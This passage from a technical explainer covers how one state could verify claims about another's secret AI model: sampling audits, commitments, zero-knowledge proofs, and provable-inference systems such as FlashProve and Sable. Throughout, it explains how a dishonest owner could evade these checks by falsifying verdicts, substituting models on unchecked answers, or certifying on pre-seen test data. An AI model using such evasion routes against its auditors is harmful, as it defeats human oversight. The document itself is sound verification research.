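If A's claim is false, the sample will very probably show a failure rate close to the true one. To pass step 3, A then has to falsify more than a fraction g/4 of the verdicts. Each of B's random checks finds a false verdict with probability at least g/4, so the number of checks B needs is proportional to 1/g. Without A's help, B would need a number of evaluations proportional to 1/g².

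The protocol that Couteau and colleagues recommend needs shorter messages. A sends only the total number of failures, then splits it into totals for the two halves of the sample. B picks a half at random, A splits that half's total the same way, and they continue until one answer is left, which B evaluates. Suppose three of eight answers are failures and A reports only one. However A splits its total, the error of two has to end up among the eight answers, so B catches it with probability at least 2/8 each time they run the protocol.

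### Fresh requests that no protocol can save

A's help doesn't reduce the number of real requests that B has to collect. Suppose one population of requests makes the model fail 50% of the time and another makes it fail 52% of the time. If B faces the second, a dishonest A can behave exactly as an honest A would with the first. B can then tell the two populations apart only from its own sample, which has to be large enough to distinguish 50% from 52% without any help. Couteau and colleagues prove that this takes a number of requests proportional to 1/g², however many messages A and B exchange, as long as the rates aren't close to 0 or 1.

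Generated requests are different. Suppose both sides have a program that turns a string of random digits into a request. B can then send a short seed that defines the whole sample. A generates and evaluates all of it, but B generates only the requests it wants to check. For g = 0.01, leaving out the constants, the numbers are:

| | Requests B collects or generates | Answers B evaluates | Answers A evaluates |
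|---|---|---|---|
| No help from A | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Help from A, real requests | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Help from A, generated requests | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

The constants are large. With error rates of 5%, the simple protocol takes about 350,600 real requests, of which B evaluates about 1,475. Without A's help, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 73,800 requests, and B has to evaluate all of them. A's help cuts B's evaluations by a factor of 50, but B has to collect nearly five times as many requests. For rates between 40% and 60%, the lower bound on the sample size is about 970 requests, much smaller than what the protocol uses.

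An honest owner will sometimes fail the test. Couteau and colleagues prove that when the claimed rate is not close to 0 or 1, a protocol can always accept an honest owner only if the two sides together examine a substantial share of all possible inputs. A treaty that used this test would need a procedure for repeating a failed check before anyone alleged a violation.

Generated requests also let many verifiers share A's work. A and its treaty partners could fix the model, the generator and the rules, and then use a public lottery draw to choose the sample. A would evaluate the sample once, and each partner could make its own random checks. Covering 20 rules instead of one would increase the sample by only about 70%, although A would still have to judge the answers under each rule. The draw must come after A has fixed its model, and A must not be able to predict the partners' checks.

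However, the result applies only to generated requests. As with any test distribution, if they differ from real use by up to τ, the verified rate can be off by up to τ, and rates within a small group can be off by much more. If requests about biology make up 10% of the generated data and τ is 2%, the failure rate among real biology requests could differ by as much as 50 percentage points. The protocol doesn't measure τ, and measuring it may take a large sample of real requests.

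### When the two sides disagree about harm

So far A and B would always give the same verdict on the same answer. Two experts may well disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and B would then take an honest difference of opinion for a lie. Couteau and colleagues therefore let A and B score answers differently. The scores may differ by any amount on a share ρ of requests and by at most γ on the rest, so the average disagreement is at most

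κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ.

Their protocol works if g > 2κ. The factor of two arises because disagreement can make an honest A look worse by κ and a dishonest A look better by κ. For yes-or-no verdicts, γ is 0 and the condition becomes g > 2ρ. They prove that no protocol works below this limit, whatever resources the two sides have, because the same verdicts from B's experts would fit both a true claim and a false one.

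With g = 0.01, the experts must disagree on fewer than one answer in 200. The number of answers B evaluates is proportional to g/(g − 2κ)², which rises steeply near that limit. Ignoring constants, this is 100 answers if the experts always agree, 400 if they disagree on 0.25% of answers, and 2,500 if they disagree on 0.4%.

The experts probably disagree rarely on ordinary requests, most of which have plainly harmless answers, and much more often on attempts to obtain forbidden help. If they disagreed on 5% of those attempts, B would need a gap of more than ten percentage points, so a claimed rate of 20% would be hard to distinguish from one of 30%.

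The protocol takes the level of disagreement as given. A has an interest in overstating it, since a higher figure obliges B to accept a wider gap, so B needs its own evidence of how often competent experts differ. The failure rate that B verifies is also based on A's scores. An agreement would have to settle in advance how the experts judge answers, perhaps with a shared set of worked examples.

### What this gives State B

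For a limit of one failure in 10,000 requests, A's help barely reduces the number of answers B must evaluate. The lower bound of 1/g² on real requests doesn't hold near a failure rate of zero, where B can use the rule of three and accept after about 30,000 clean answers without A's help. For a small failure rate p, the number of answers B must evaluate is roughly proportional to p/g² without help and proportional to 1/g with help. Help therefore reduces the number by a factor of about p/g, which is large only if the failure rate is much larger than the gap.

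The parties could choose a distribution in which failures are more common, such as one containing only attempts to obtain forbidden help. With a failure rate of 20% and a gap of one percentage point, the factor is about 20, ignoring constants.

All of this assumes that B can reliably evaluate the model on the requests it chooses to check. Couteau and colleagues give both sides direct access to the same model, which must stay fixed from before the audit begins. They say their framework does not cover an owner who changes the model after learning the sample. If A's servers produce the answers B uses for its checks, A can make those answers match its false verdicts, and the single-channel argument applies again.

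An efficient-prover proof could close this gap. A would first commit to its weights, and each request would include the random seed, so that every request had only one correct answer. A would then prove, for each answer B checked, that the committed weights produced it. In the example with g = 0.01, A would supply about 1,475 proofs instead of the 73,800 that B would need if it evaluated every answer in its own sample. Whether B could rely on these proofs without seeing the weights depends on what a proof about a secret input can establish.

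## Proving facts about a secret model: commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

State B wants to check a proof about State A's weights, which it can't see. State A has to use a commitment to fix the weights before the proof starts, and a zero-knowledge proof to avoid revealing them.

### How a commitment works

To commit to a file of weights m, A picks a long random number ρ and computes

com = Commit(m; ρ).

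A publishes com and keeps m and ρ secret. In the simplest design, Commit applies a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, to m followed by ρ. A could later open the commitment by revealing m and ρ, and B would check them by recomputing com. When the weights are secret, A never opens the commitment and instead proves statements about its contents.

A commitment has to have two properties:

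- Hiding: com gives away nothing useful about m. Suppose an attacker names two files, A tosses a coin to decide which one to commit to, and the attacker sees com. The attacker can't guess the file noticeably more than half the time.
- Binding: nobody can find two different files, each with its own random number, that produce the same com.

Hiding depends on ρ. Without it, B could hash any file it suspected A of using, such as a public model, and check whether the result matched A's commitment.

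No commitment scheme can be both hiding and binding against opponents with unlimited computing power. If com fits every possible file, an owner with unlimited power can find a second file that fits. If com fits only one file, a reader with unlimited power can search for it. A language model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes and a typical hash takes up 32 bytes, so an enormous number of files share each commitment. Binding then means that the owner can't find a second file, even though many exist.

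### A proof that reveals nothing

A zero-knowledge proof involves a public statement x and a secret w, called the witness, which shows that x is true. Both sides agree on an efficient check that accepts the pair (x, w) only if w is evidence for x. The prover must convince the verifier that it holds such a w without revealing anything else about w.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, gave a protocol for a puzzle about colouring. Suppose a map has 100 borders, and A knows how to colour the countries with three colours so that no two neighbours match. A proves this as follows:

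1. A shuffles the three colours at random, for example by turning everything red to blue, blue to green and green to red. It then commits to each country's colour separately.
2. B picks one of the 100 borders at random.
3. A opens the two commitments for the countries on either side, and B checks that the colours differ.

They repeat this many times, with a new shuffle each time. If A has no valid colouring, at least one border separates two countries of the same colour, so B catches A with probability at least 1/100 in each round. After 1,400 rounds, the chance that B has not caught A is below one in a million.

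In each round B sees two different colours, chosen at random, and A reshuffles the colours before the next round so that B can't combine what it sees to reconstruct the whole map. Cryptographers define "reveals nothing" precisely using a simulator, a program that doesn't know the secret but produces records B can't tell apart from real ones. The simulator guesses which border B will pick, commits to two different random colours there, and commits to arbitrary colours everywhere else. If B picks another border, the simulator discards the attempt and starts again. It needs about 100 attempts per round, and the records it keeps look like A's. B could therefore learn anything it learns from A by running the simulator alone. The real conversation is still convincing because A can't discard a round that goes badly.

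Goldreich and his co-authors' definition requires a simulator for every efficient verifier, including one that breaks the rules to extract information. Some security analyses cover only a verifier that follows the protocol and then studies the record. State A should insist on the stronger definition because B is a rival government.

B can't convince other treaty members by showing them a recording of the conversation, because B could have made the recording with the simulator. To give every member the same assurance, the parties can take the challenges from a public lottery draw, or compute them by applying a hash function to A's messages. The second method turns the conversation into a written proof that any member can check, provided the hash function's outputs are as unpredictable as random numbers.

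### What the theorems allow

The colouring puzzle is NP-complete, so a prover can translate any NP statement into it. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson concluded that every NP statement has a zero-knowledge proof if secure encryption exists. Goldreich's *Zero-Knowledge and Secure Computation* states the assumption as the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For instance, a prover can show that a list of 3-SAT conditions has a solution without revealing the solution, or even whether any solution has x₁ equal to x₃. An outside researcher who had found a bad input for a public network could therefore prove that such an input exists without revealing it.

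In 1988 Michael Ben-Or and six co-authors extended the result to every statement that has an interactive proof. In the sumcheck protocol, for example, A commits to each formula instead of sending it, and B replies with random challenges as before. At the end, A proves in zero knowledge that the committed formulas would have passed all of B's checks. This claim is an NP statement, so the earlier theorem covers it.

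The secrecy of the weights therefore doesn't by itself prevent proof. If B could check a claim quickly with the weights in hand, A can prove the claim without handing them over. A could even prove the universal claim this way, although the honest prover would face the same exponential work as before. The difficulties that open weights don't remove also remain, including the lack of a formula for "harmless". A proof that exists in theory can also require far too much computation for a large model.

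Proofs about committed weights need a stronger kind of soundness than usual, because they must show that A has a file with the claimed property, not just that such a file exists. So many files share each commitment that there is almost certainly one that matches A's commitment and answers every test question correctly, even if nobody has ever seen it. B would therefore learn nothing from a proof that such a file exists.

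Cryptographers call this requirement knowledge soundness. They define it with an extractor, an algorithm that runs the prover's program, rewinds it and runs it again with different challenges until it recovers the witness. If A can convince B with probability P, the extractor must succeed with probability at least P minus a small error. B can't use the extractor to steal the weights, because B can't rewind A's computers.

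People in the cryptocurrency industry often call a proof "ZK" when it is merely short, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of cryptographic tools for AI. A proof can be short and quick to check but still leak information about its secret input, so buyers should be careful with the label.

### Ninety right answers out of a hundred

Suppose A wants to show that its secret model is good at answering multiple-choice questions about chemistry.

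1. A publishes a commitment to its weights.
2. B draws 100 questions at random from an agreed distribution and sends them to A with the correct answers.
3. A runs the model and proves in zero knowledge that it knows weights and a random number that produce the commitment, and that a model with those weights gets at least 90 of the 100 questions right.

If the proof passes, B knows that A has weights that match the commitment and score at least 90 on this test. B doesn't know whether the score was 90 or 100, or which questions the model got wrong.

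B can also be 95% confident that the model's true accuracy is at least 83.6%, because a model with exactly that accuracy would score 90 or more only about 5% of the time. But an honest owner whose model has a true accuracy of exactly 90% would fail the test 42% of the time.

The proof also gets around the problem of a channel that A controls. A can no longer pass by returning the answers of some better model, unless it has committed to that better model. But B still hasn't learned several things it may care about:

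- Whether the questions represent real use. The proof covers the distribution B drew from and no other.
- Whether A deploys these weights. A would have to attach a proof to each answer its users receive, showing that the committed weights produced it. If only A's ministries use the model, B never sees those answers.
- Whether A has another model, since the proof concerns only the one inside the commitment.

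For the behaviour claim, which needs a judge to mark the answers, the parties could make an agreed judge network part of the statement.

The statement being proved may reveal things that A wants to keep secret. B has to know which computation the proof is about, and in a straightforward design this means knowing the model's architecture, including the number of layers, their widths and the operations they perform. To hide this, A could describe a larger network than it has and fill the unused part with zeros, or make the architecture part of the witness and prove that a general-purpose program ran the model correctly. Both options require more computation, and B would still learn an upper limit on the model's size. Goldreich and colleagues point out that a real verifier may also be able to infer how many steps the prover took from the delay before each message, which their basic definition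 doesn't cover.

Statements that are harmless individually can also reveal too much together. The test has 101 possible scores, so B could find the exact score by asking A to prove that it meets each of seven well-chosen thresholds and noting which proofs A couldn't give. With 100 separate statements, one for each question, B could learn which questions the model got wrong. An agreement should therefore fix the full list of statements in advance.

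### A valid proof about the wrong data

In the chemistry test, B drew its questions after A had committed. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that an owner who had seen the audit data first could certify over 99% accuracy on that data for a model that was right less than 30% of the time on fresh data from the same distribution.

The proof system and the commitment both did their jobs. The trouble lay in the definition of a successful audit. Write h for the model, S for the audit data and t for the highest error rate the auditor will accept. The proof establishes

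f(h, S) = 1, meaning that the share of errors h makes on S is at most t.

The auditor wants to know

F(h) = 1, meaning that the probability of an error on a new example is at most t.

Ordinary soundness concerns a fixed statement that includes S, so a proof can be perfectly sound about f and carry no information about F. Inferring F from f is a statistical step that is valid only if S is independent of h. B's 83.6% in the chemistry example relied on the same condition.

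Luck and colleagues then examined nine published schemes for certifying secret models and found six at least partly vulnerable. In three of the six, the owner supplies the data the certificate is based on. One of these, by Garcia Bourrée and others, doesn't use a cryptographic proof. The other three vulnerable schemes prove accuracy and don't specify when the owner sees the test, but their designers suggest using public datasets, which an owner could study beforehand.

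Three schemes offer some protection against this problem. In one, by Daniel Kang and co-authors, the owner commits to the model before the customer reveals the test, and the owner and the customer each put down a deposit. The owner loses its deposit if it can't prove the promised accuracy. The other two schemes rely on requests from real customers, which State B may not have. None of the three formally guarantees anything about data beyond the examples it covers.

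The evidence is strongest for decision trees, a much simpler kind of model, because Luck and colleagues have a proof for them. Their results for neural networks are preliminary, and they didn't test language models. This gives B little reassurance, because the definition has the same gap for every kind of model. In some cases, knowing only part of the audit data was enough.

### Commit first, then draw the test

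The corrected definition makes the distribution part of the guarantee. Since no finite test can measure an error rate exactly, Luck and colleagues allow a margin δ on each side. For accuracy, they use these conditions:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| An honest model deserves to pass | True error rate at most t |
| The proof goes through | Error rate on the sample at most t + δ |
| What the auditor may conclude | True error rate at most t + 2δ |

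By Hoeffding's inequality, a model whose true error rate is at most t fails on n fresh examples with probability at most 2 exp(−2nδ²). A model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ passes with probability at most that bound plus the proof system's small error. For example, if t is 10% and δ is two percentage points, 10,000 examples bring both probabilities below one in 1,000. B then accepts the model if its error rate on the sample is at most 12%, and concludes that its true error rate is at most 14%.

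The earlier test of A's behaviour claim, which allowed up to 22 failures in about 314,000 questions, fits the same pattern. In that test, a deserving model is one that fails at most half as often as the limit.

The protocol that meets this definition follows the same order as the chemistry example. The owner commits, the auditor draws independent samples, and the owner proves the result. Committing fixes the model, so a bad model passes only if the draw is lucky. But a second file that fits the commitment exists, so the formal argument runs the extractor on two different draws. Either the same weights pass both tests, or A has opened one commitment in two ways, which the binding property rules out.

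The agreement has to ensure that the questions are drawn independently of the model A commits to. If A's intelligence service copies B's question bank before A commits, the guarantee fails even though every step of the protocol looks correct. A must also name a single commitment before each draw, because it could otherwise prepare several and pick the one that did best. The agreement must limit repeated attempts as well. If each test wrongly passes a bad model 5% of the time, an owner who can retry with new questions has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

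B can't reuse the questions either, because the protocol shows them to A, and any model that A trains or chooses afterwards is no longer independent of them. Luck and colleagues describe three ways around this, each with drawbacks: collecting fresh data regularly, hiding the test from the owner with secure multiparty computation, and auditing continuously on users' requests. State B may need 314,000 questions for every new version of the model. The cheapest source is probably generated requests, with a new public lottery draw after each commitment.

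This remedy doesn't extend to claims about training. A can prove that an agreed training procedure, run on committed data, produces the committed weights, but A chooses the data and B has no fresh sample to draw. For privacy guarantees that depend on the training data, Luck and colleagues suggest having each person sign their own record so that the model's owner can't invent or duplicate records. They leave the details to future work.

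Signatures would not be enough to verify A's claim that it used fewer than C operations. A could prove that training these weights on this data took fewer than C operations, but the proof would not count abandoned attempts or the computation used to make the data, for instance if another large model wrote it.

### Assumptions that have to outlast a treaty

All of these protocols assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, and a treaty that relies on them may need that assumption to hold for decades. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, two years before the invention of RSA, a widely used encryption and signature method. RSA is secure only as long as nobody can factor the product of two large primes.

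In September 2026, Weis announced that he had factored an 896-bit challenge number with Anthropic's model Claude (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). This was the second factoring record in 16 days, though 2048-bit numbers remain out of reach for ordinary computers (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Kovacs reports that AI agents then found two ways to make 1024-bit keys easier to attack (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). None of these results breaks a scheme with a sensible key length, but the difficulty of factoring is a poor basis for a guarantee that must hold for decades.

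The consequences of a broken cryptographic assumption depend on whether secrecy or soundness depended on it. In the protocol of Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, soundness holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but secrecy depends on the assumption. If the assumption failed in 2040, anyone who had kept the messages might recover information about the weights. With the short commitments that practical schemes use, soundness depends on an assumption too. If that assumption failed, A could prove false statements from then on, and B could still rely on older proofs only if A had been unable to cheat when it made them.

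B may be unable to tell when that was. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses they disclosed in December while testing unreleased models, and said the flaws had always existed in the underlying mathematics. B is trying to check an owner with a powerful secret model, who might be the first to discover such a flaw.

Commitments and proofs can be built from hash functions alone, without relying on factoring or similar problems. *Sable*'s soundness bound, which is stated in terms of the number of hash evaluations, is an example of this kind of guarantee. Known quantum algorithms speed up attacks on good hash functions much less than they speed up factoring, and designers can compensate by using longer hash outputs. NIST's post-quantum standards include a signature method based only on hash functions.

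Hash functions can fail too. The US government published SHA-1 in 1995, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, which is a failure of binding. Some proof systems use newer hash functions that require less computation to prove things about but have had fewer years of scrutiny.

The main alternative, lattice-based cryptography, is also under study. In November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for attacking the structured lattices behind several NIST standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, concludes that the attack doesn't break lattice-based cryptography. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, judges the attack far from practical but expects improvements. The group recommends building systems whose components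 are easy to replace and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations.

A treaty could use both ideas. While the old commitment is still binding, A can publish a new one of a different design and prove in zero knowledge that both contain the same weights. A could also use two designs from the start, so that it would have to break both to substitute other weights. This weakens secrecy, though, because a reader could learn about the weights by breaking either one. A can avoid that risk by choosing two designs that hide the weights even from a reader with unlimited computing power.

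## What it costs to prove inference and training

With the best systems published by November 2026, proving how a secret model produced an answer takes roughly 40 to 95 times as much computing time as producing the answer. State A wouldn't have enough computing power to prove every answer from a busy service, but it could prove a sample. Nobody has yet proved a whole training run of a large model.

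### Why a proof takes more work

Proof systems built on the sumcheck protocol use whole numbers modulo a prime, where an equation either holds exactly or fails. The chips that run AI models use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. With 16 digits, (10²⁰ + 1) − 10²⁰ equals 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 equals 1. Such a small difference can change one word of an answer and then every word after it. The owner therefore has to replace the model with an integer version in which every rounding step has only one correct result.

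The prover must also show that no intermediate total exceeded the prime. A larger total would be indistinguishable from a smaller number, as 110 is from 9 modulo 101. *Sable* uses a prime close to 2³¹ because numbers of that size are fast to compute with, but a single sum inside a large model can reach 2²⁹ or 2³⁰, so the prover has to bound every such sum.

Matrix multiplication suits these proofs because checking a product with sumcheck takes much less work than computing it. Other steps are less suited, such as rounding and softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Many systems handle these steps with a table of permitted input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. To prove 4,096 tokens of a model with 32 billion parameters, *Sable* needs about 108 billion lookups, or 26 million per token.

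Finally, the prover must commit to the intermediate results of every layer, which a model normally discards after use. For 16,384 tokens of the same model, these total about 600 billion numbers, or 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each. No single chip has that much memory, so the prover works through the model layer by layer and recomputes some results.

### From zkLLM to FlashProve

A 2024 system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. It hid the weights, but at 13 minutes per pass it was far too slow for a commercial service. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how several groups have over the past two years been narrowing the gap between the time it takes to prove a model's computation and the time it takes to run it.

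On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter open-weight model. Maverick is a mixture of experts, a model with many alternative blocks that uses only a few of them for each token. The prover's work depends mainly on the parameters active at a time, about 16 billion.

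Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and a verifier without the weights or a GPU can check it in about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. The prover must first commit to the weights, which takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that researchers had produced a proof for Maverick only once before, at 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

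The speed depends on batching requests. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that a batch of 24 requests takes about 221 seconds, or just over nine seconds each. A request on its own runs at only 17 tokens per second and takes about a minute.

The proof took about 72 times as much GPU time as an ordinary installation of Maverick on eight H100s, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that this comparison is with prefill, in which a model reads a text in one go. Models take longer per token to write than to read, so the overhead should be somewhat lower relative to the total GPU time for an answer.

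### What a FlashProve proof leaves out

The proof concerns an integer version of a compressed copy of Maverick that stores each weight in 4 bits. *Sable* reports that when the two versions always choose the most probable next token (greedy decoding), their choices differ at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the differences were independent, fewer than one in 1,000 answers of 100 tokens would match word for word. The integer version may be just as good, but it is a different model, so State B would have to test that version and State A would have to deploy it.

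Each request can contain at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words of question and answer together. Models that reason at length before answering write far more than that. Longer texts also require more computation per token, because the computation for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, grows with the square of the length.

By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the greedy choice that follows the text in the window. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but against a looser standard than greedy choice. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which most services use to vary their answers, and an answer still passes if the provider cuts it short.

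The team proved the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge property in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. But as Pogorelec reports, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol. An error in the proving program can't make a false claim pass, because soundness holds whatever the prover does, but it could leak A's weights. B should worry more about errors in the verifying program. FlashProve includes a slow verifier written in Lean, which B could use to recheck the most important proofs.

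Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress", but it makes State B's tests feasible. Suppose A's model has 100 billion active parameters, the proving time per active parameter stays the same, and checking a whole answer takes no longer than checking one token. Each proof would take about 57 seconds on an H100. Proofs for the 30,000 clean answers in B's behaviour test would take about 20 days on one H100, or one day on 20 of them. If proofs for this larger model were no slower to check, B could verify them all in about seven hours on a 24-core computer, checking one proof per core.

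### Longer answers and ordinary arithmetic

*Sable*, also from November 2026, covers some of what FlashProve omits. Each proof covers every token of an answer, the stopping rule, and any random sampling, which is determined by a seed the server did not choose. Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens.

| System | Model | Tokens | GPU | Time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | Yes |
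| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 16 billion active | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | About 221 s | Yes |
| *Sable* | 32 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | No |
| *Sable* | 32 billion | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 s | No |

Generating a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with Sable's own integer software, and about 90 times as long as computing them with a fast conventional system. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, a proof covering 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents.

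The last column of the table is decisive for State A because the proofs reveal some values from inside the computation. *Sable* estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, and B's test of 30,000 answers would exceed that. Sable's designer intends the current version for open-weight models and has not yet built the zero-knowledge layer that A would need.

Both systems require A to serve an integer model. If A served the floating-point original instead, its outputs would sometimes differ from the integer model's, and A could not prove those answers even though they were honest. Song shows that these failures also leak information, because whether a proof succeeds depends on hidden values inside the model.

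FlashProve-Next, Song's own design rather than an Anthropic release, leaves the floating-point service unchanged. After completing an answer, the provider commits to a record of the computation and proves that randomly chosen blocks are correct to within a rounding margin. Each check starts from the inputs the server actually used, so rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer. In tests on five models, none of about 1.85 million honestly computed matrix-multiplication blocks fell outside the margin.

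In exchange, the proof establishes a much weaker claim. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and always pass. If exactly half of the computation is bad, 105 random checks all miss it with probability 1/2¹⁰⁵. The sample has to be this large because a hash function chooses the checks, so a dishonest provider can keep trying in private until it gets a set that misses the bad computation. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success is about one in two trillion.

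The default settings use three such sets, or 315 checks in all. Lowering the tolerance from 50% to 10% takes 2,073 checks and makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work. A challenge from outside, such as a lottery draw, makes private retries much harder. Song's version for that case uses 153 checks with a less strict error limit.

These settings make sense against a company that wants to save money by running a cheaper model. They suit State B less well, because a few altered tokens could be the ones that matter. Song also excludes cheats designed around the system's own checks, and estimates that one of them could avoid about 70% of the work on the prompt. The system is also slow, taking 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for a model with only 600 million parameters. Song has not yet built the simulator that would show this version reveals nothing.

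### Proving one answer in a thousand

Once A has deployed its model, it can prove a random sample of its answers. At 94 times the cost of serving, proving one answer in 1,000 adds 9.4% to A's computing costs. If A secretly used another model for 1% of answers, one random check would miss this 99% of the time, but 299 checks would all miss it with probability

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 4.95%.

So 299 checks give B just over a 95% chance of catching A. The table shows how this number changes with the share of substituted answers. The last column uses FlashProve's speed on Maverick.

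| Share of answers substituted | Checks for a 95% chance | Answers served if A proves 1 in 1,000 | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29,000 | 4 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 299,000 | 46 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3 million | 8 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30 million | 77 hours |

The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many answers A serves in total, so a larger service can prove a smaller share of its answers. But if A serves a million answers and 1,000 are checked at random, a single substituted answer has only a one in 1,000 chance of being checked. Spot checks can therefore limit how often A substitutes another model, but they can't guarantee that a particular unchecked answer came from the right one.

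Closely related models were the hardest case for tests based on answers alone. With 200 questions, API-TAIL often missed a service that sent 10% of requests to the previous release of the same model. Checking proofs for 200 complete answers would miss a 10% substitution less than one time in a billion, provided the substitute's answers differ from the committed model's.

That advantage depends on proving the whole answer. Suppose A's substitute is a fine-tuned copy that picks the same token as the committed model 95% of the time. A proof of one random token would expose only 5% of the substituted answers. If A substituted 1% of answers, B would need about 6,000 checks instead of 299.

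These figures also depend on A not knowing which answers B will check. If A knew in advance, it could use the committed model for those answers and another model for the rest, and every proof would still be valid. A therefore has to commit to its answers before anyone chooses the sample.

A Merkle tree does this efficiently. A hashes each record, consisting of the request, the random seed and the answer. It then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until a single hash, called the root, is left, and publishes the root. To reveal one of a million records later, A sends only that record and 20 hashes, from which B can recompute the root. A public lottery draw can then pick the records that A must prove, and the agreement should count a missing proof as a failure. A can keep the users' requests secret by making them private inputs to the zero-knowledge proof.

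The root commits A to its log, but the log may not match what A's users received. Users can check this by asking A to show that the root covers the answers they received. If the only users are A's ministries, B can't count on them to report a mismatch, so B learns only that the logged answers came from the committed weights.

### Cheaper checks that assume more

Statistical checks require much less computation. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a compact fingerprint of the model's activations with each answer. Unlike an ordinary hash, which changes completely if a single digit changes, the fingerprint stays similar when the activations are similar, so it tolerates small differences between chips. The verifier runs the same model on the same text and compares fingerprints. In the experiments, *TOPLOC* detected every change to the model, the prompt or the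 numerical precision, with no false alarms.

Those results cover only the changes the researchers tried, which is a weaker guarantee than soundness against every strategy. A more basic obstacle for State B is that the verifier needs the weights, so B can't use the method on A's secret model. A company that rents computers to run its own model could use the method to check the provider.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, published in March 2026, describes a way to check inference without rerunning the model. The prover commits to the activation of every neuron. The verifier picks a random output neuron, checks its value against the neurons that feed into it, then picks one of those and repeats the check until it reaches the input. The verifier follows a path because checking isolated neurons didn't work well. A false answer often left the early layers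 consistent and caused errors only in the late layers, which every path passes through.

Producing such a proof takes milliseconds, but the argument for its reliability depends on the observation that two models with very different outputs also differ in many of their activations. Experiments on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, supported this, and several attempts to forge a convincing record failed. The formal guarantee covers only the substitution of a model that behaves substantially differently. A random path would pass through a single wrong value in a layer of 4,096 neurons only about once in 4,096 tries.

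The basic protocol also reveals the activations and weights along each path, so A would object to repeated use. The researchers offer a second protocol in which two servers run the model and the verifier finds the first step where they disagree. This takes few rounds even for a huge computation, but one of the servers has to be honest, so State B would need an honest party that already holds A's weights.

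### Proving a training run

Training repeats three steps, often hundreds of thousands of times or more. The model processes a batch of data, a backward pass computes how each weight should change, and an update changes the weights. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and co-authors reported an estimate that proving all these steps with existing methods would multiply the cost by about 500,000. At that rate, proving a $100 million training run would cost about $50 trillion.

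In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that a different design would add only about 2% to 10% to the trainer's costs. They think a working prototype is possible within about 36 months, or by mid-2029. Their design has five stages:

1. Before training, the trainer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and an exact description of a training step. The auditor sees only hashes, so the model's architecture stays secret.
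2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The trainer runs one step on them and proves that it followed the description.
3. During training, the trainer publishes Merkle roots of six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step. Devices on the network separately record hashes of the messages between machines.
4. The auditor signs the record so that the trainer can no longer change it, and then picks random steps and random entries to check.
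5. The trainer reruns those steps on its own chips and proves in zero knowledge that the chosen entries follow from the committed weights and data.

The proof confirms that the chosen values match the published roots and recalculates only those values, not the whole training computation. This makes it practical to use a compute-intensive check that works directly on floating-point numbers, so the trainer wouldn't need an integer version of the model. The check splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits and verifies the rounding with integer equations.

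If at least 1% of the entries in a set are wrong, 4,605 random checks miss them all with a probability below 10⁻²⁰. If only 0.001% are wrong, the same number of checks finds an error about 4.5% of the time. Checking random training steps has a similar limit. If the trainer falsified one step in a run of a million steps, checking 1,000 random steps would include it only 0.1% of the time.

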